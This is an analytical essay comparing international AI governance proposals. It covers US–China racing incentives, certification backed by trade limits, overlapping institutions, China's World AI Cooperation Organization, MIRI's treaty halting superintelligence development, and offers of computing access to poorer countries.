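The United States does better by racing whatever China does. Racing gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both held back.

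Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these numbers leave out much of the danger, because even the winner of a race could lose control of its AI or provoke a preventive war. Suppose this lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, and for racing together from 2 to 1. If *p* is the chance that China holds back, restraint is worth 3*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half. Each government would need only reasonable confidence that the other will hold back, which inspections or a record of honest incident notices could provide.

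With the original payoffs, no amount of confidence would help. The case for starting with these two countries therefore depends heavily on whether their leaders believe that a race could hurt the winner. It also depends on whether outsiders can check compliance. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can audit. Outsiders can already audit some limits, but not a cap on training at a working data centre.

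Other countries object that two governments would be writing rules for everyone. An opinion article on Singapore Law Watch in July 2026 argued that AI is too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states, and called for an international agency. The usual reply is that a global agreement would achieve little without these two countries. Participants in the July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues doubted that the General Assembly would produce anything substantive unless the two first cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models. This is a good reason to let them start, but not to leave the others out for long.

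### Certified regulators and trade limits

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would use trade to make states join. They proposed these steps shortly before the Bletchley summit:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for frontier AI and help each other set up national regulators.
2. A global summit sets milestones, and within six months states agree on the structure of an International AI Organization.
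3. The organisation examines each state's regulator and certifies the states that meet the standards. It does not certify companies.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods made with AI in uncertified states, and can stop exporting AI chips to them.
5. After some lead time, a state can be certified only if its own laws contain these trade limits.

The last step addresses a common weakness of international rules: governments usually have to act together to punish a violator, and each would rather leave that to the others. Under this step, every member's law would impose the punishment automatically, so it would take effect unless governments acted together to stop it.

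Much of this would not need a treaty. The plan borrows from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes a list of countries with weak controls. Banks elsewhere treat the listed countries with more suspicion, which gives those countries' governments a reason to strengthen their controls.

A small group could begin while the wider talks continue, and it would put pressure on those talks. But the plan assumes that a state values access to the group's market more than freedom from its rules. A group without the United States and China would struggle to meet this condition. If European and Asian governments banned American goods made with AI, they would lose much of the software their own companies use. As of late 2026, companies also use AI for so many tasks that customs officers could hardly tell which goods to stop.

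Trager and colleagues try to make membership acceptable to the leading states by leaving out military AI and having national regulators inspect the companies, so that foreign officials would not see the companies' secrets. An import ban limited to access to frontier models would be easier to enforce but would hurt outsiders less. The summits did not take up the idea and relied on companies' voluntary commitments instead.

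### Many overlapping bodies

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick proposed a "global regime complex" for AI in 2024, one of several proposals cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions with none in overall charge. Each institution takes up the tasks it is ready for, and governments connect the results later. AI governance already works much like this. For instance, New York and California have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident without waiting for a national or international one.

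The UN could do some of the connecting. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) sets out a roadmap of several years with six results:

- a global framework for evaluating frontier AI
- a declaration on AI and reliable information
- a framework for skills and access
- guidelines for governments' own use of AI
- a mechanism to make national rules work together
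- a paper on how the various institutions could fit together

The Dialogue has only one session left, so the roadmap first needs a longer mandate.

The best argument for using several bodies is that if one fails, the others can carry on. But governments and companies may choose whichever body has the lightest requirements, or split into rival groups. In July 2026 a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models, outside the existing network of testing institutes. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that works on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths.

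Defenders can answer that shared technical standards often connect rival systems. Such standards work for labels and incident reports, where a mismatch is inconvenient but tolerable. They would be much less adequate if a company were about to release a model that nobody could control, because no institution in such a system would have the authority to stop the release.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

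China is setting up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai, its planned headquarters. An article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog describes it as a treaty-based body that could harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance and help transfer technology.

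It had not reached that point by August 2026. Chinese officials said they were speeding up its creation, but participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw few clear commitments and described it as more about appearances. The signatories included no Western countries and few African ones. China mainly promises to help members build their own AI, so membership and practical help will probably come first, and any strict safety rules much later.

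This could still matter for the other plans. A state that gets models and training through Shanghai has less to lose if a Western group excludes it. But an organisation with dozens of members could help China bring those members into a later agreement with the United States.

### An early treaty to halt work towards superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted the most demanding of these plans in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI thinks AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods.

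Their treaty would start with confidence-building and transparency and add costlier measures as leaders became more worried. The United States and China would lead a coalition, win over other states with security and access to AI, and use sanctions against those that refused. The full treaty would contain these rules:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
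| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Groups of chips with more than the power of 16 H100s | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Forbidden |
| Use of existing models | Allowed |

The training limit is so low that DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow. The limit on chips suits the training limit, however, because a group too small for inspectors to monitor could hardly train a forbidden model. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to do 10²² operations but five years to do 10²⁴.

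The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include a research field with years of success at making AI reliably follow human intentions, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project.

Scher and colleagues want governments to act early because a dangerous model is much harder to control once it exists. Inspectors would then have to watch everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. They also cite research suggesting that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, so ordinary computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. To prevent this, they would restrict research, which they concede is normally a bad idea.

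Critics can object that the treaty would delay medicines and other benefits for decades to prevent a disaster that may never happen, and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and chips. Scher and colleagues answer that such abuse would be less bad than the result of an unrestricted race, which could leave superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. They defend the delay by arguing that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. That argument is persuasive for anyone who accepts the 10% figure, but in a 2023 survey they cite, only 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

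Scher and colleagues also admit that the political will for the treaty does not exist. They wrote a full text with commentary so that leaders can move quickly if that changes.

In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026), Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton also argue that warnings from technology company leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for example, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. A government that ignores activists may find such a statement from a developer harder to dismiss. But a legal argument cannot replace states' consent, because a new treaty binds only the states that join it.

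### Do small steps build trust or use up time?

Advocates of small steps point out that governments cannot begin by inspecting each other's most secret data centres, because they have no common definitions, few trained inspectors and little trust in each other. A government that keeps a modest promise gives its rival some reason to believe the next one. This raises *p* in the calculation above, and may make restraint sensible where it was not before.

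People who want a comprehensive treaty soon worry that a long period of confidence-building would make the treaty harder to enforce, because a dangerous model may need fewer chips each year. They also worry that small steps could reduce public pressure to do more, as the partial nuclear test ban did.

The two camps disagree less than this suggests, because Scher and colleagues also include small steps in their plan and note that arms control has historically developed in stages. But they reject waiting for years between the steps. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how soon AI could become uncontrollable, and whether leaders will act before a disaster makes the danger obvious.

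If the politics changed, a chip register or a team of trained inspectors would make a strict treaty possible sooner. A general declaration would contribute much less, even if both took a year to negotiate. The criticism that small steps waste time is therefore fair for only some of them.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a conditional treaty, which could reduce the dispute by making if-then commitments binding. Governments would still have to agree on the condition, and the United States would have to want a treaty at all.

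### The case against any global regime

The Trump administration does not want one. It rejects international control of American AI and argues that the United States has to stay ahead. Its 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In Geneva in July 2026, White House adviser Katie Strickland emphasised adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty.

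Its domestic policy follows the same reasoning. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, so the government can hardly promise other states that it will license its companies.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, break the case for it into four assumptions:

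- Developers can soon build AI that matches the best humans at every kind of thinking.
- Whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else.
- A country's security therefore depends on who gets there first.
- A rival is already racing, or soon will be.

Some supporters add that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so a slowdown would also slow safety research. This is a serious objection to a long halt, since methods that work on weak models may fail on stronger ones. It is a weaker objection to testing rules or incident notices, which leave the models available for study.

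Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to succeed could dominate the rest. They also argue that one country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race, so the fourth assumption can be self-fulfilling. They think cooperation could deliver most of the benefits at much less risk. The American position leaves some room for cooperation, because the administration has accepted US-led coalitions and direct talks with China.

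Others doubt international law but do not want a race. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) asks whether governments should use it for AI at all. National laws are often faster and easier to correct. But they cannot protect a country from a dangerous model built abroad, so the argument for relying on them is stronger for ordinary consumer rules than for the gravest risks.

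### Access to computing as part of a bargain

For many poorer countries, the first problem is that they have too little AI. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite figures showing that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91% in Europe. A government in that position may reasonably ask why it should assign its few experts to limiting frontier models it cannot build.

In July 2026, Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a network for building skills. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes developing these initiatives as a key task for the next Secretary-General. Chinese companies already supply models that anyone can download, which gives poorer countries an alternative to waiting for the UN or accepting American terms.

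Most of the plans therefore offer access in exchange for participation. The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would share safe AI and monitor companies for states that lack a capable regulator. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention the "windfall clause", under which a company promises to give away profits above a very high level, such as 1% of world economic output (more than $1 trillion a year). No company earns close to that today, so the promise costs almost nothing now, and companies may be more willing to make it before they have such profits.

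Access and safety can conflict, because chips spread across more countries are harder to track. The regional chip pools that participants proposed in Bridgetown could solve part of this problem. Several countries would share one large facility, which inspectors could monitor more easily than many small ones. Poorer states would need a guarantee that nobody could cut them off in a political dispute, as the United States did to users of Anthropic's models in June.

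### Where the plans agree

The periods below are approximate, and "medium term" means roughly 2028 to the early 2030s.

| Period | Step | Plans that include it | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 2027 | Common methods for testing models | CIGI, Washington–Beijing, certification, overlapping bodies | MIRI relies on limits on computation because it does not trust tests to predict danger |
| | Confidence-building, such as incident notices | Washington–Beijing, MIRI | MIRI treats it as preparation for a halt |
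| | Records of who owns AI chips | Certification, MIRI | Trager and colleagues would explore a register; MIRI would also search for existing chips |
| | Help with computing and skills | CIGI, certification, overlapping bodies, MIRI | Some treat it as a goal in itself, others mainly as a reward for joining |
| Medium term | Common minimum rules for developers | CIGI, Washington–Beijing, certification | Two governments, a core group or a wider organisation could write them |
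| | Limits on chip sales to outsiders | Certification, MIRI, and CIGI if AI advances quickly | Certification also restricts imports |
| Long term | International control or monitoring of the most advanced development | CIGI, MIRI | CIGI would open a joint laboratory; MIRI would allow such a project only after a long halt |
| | A ban on systems too dangerous to control | CIGI, MIRI | MIRI would impose it as soon as leaders were willing |
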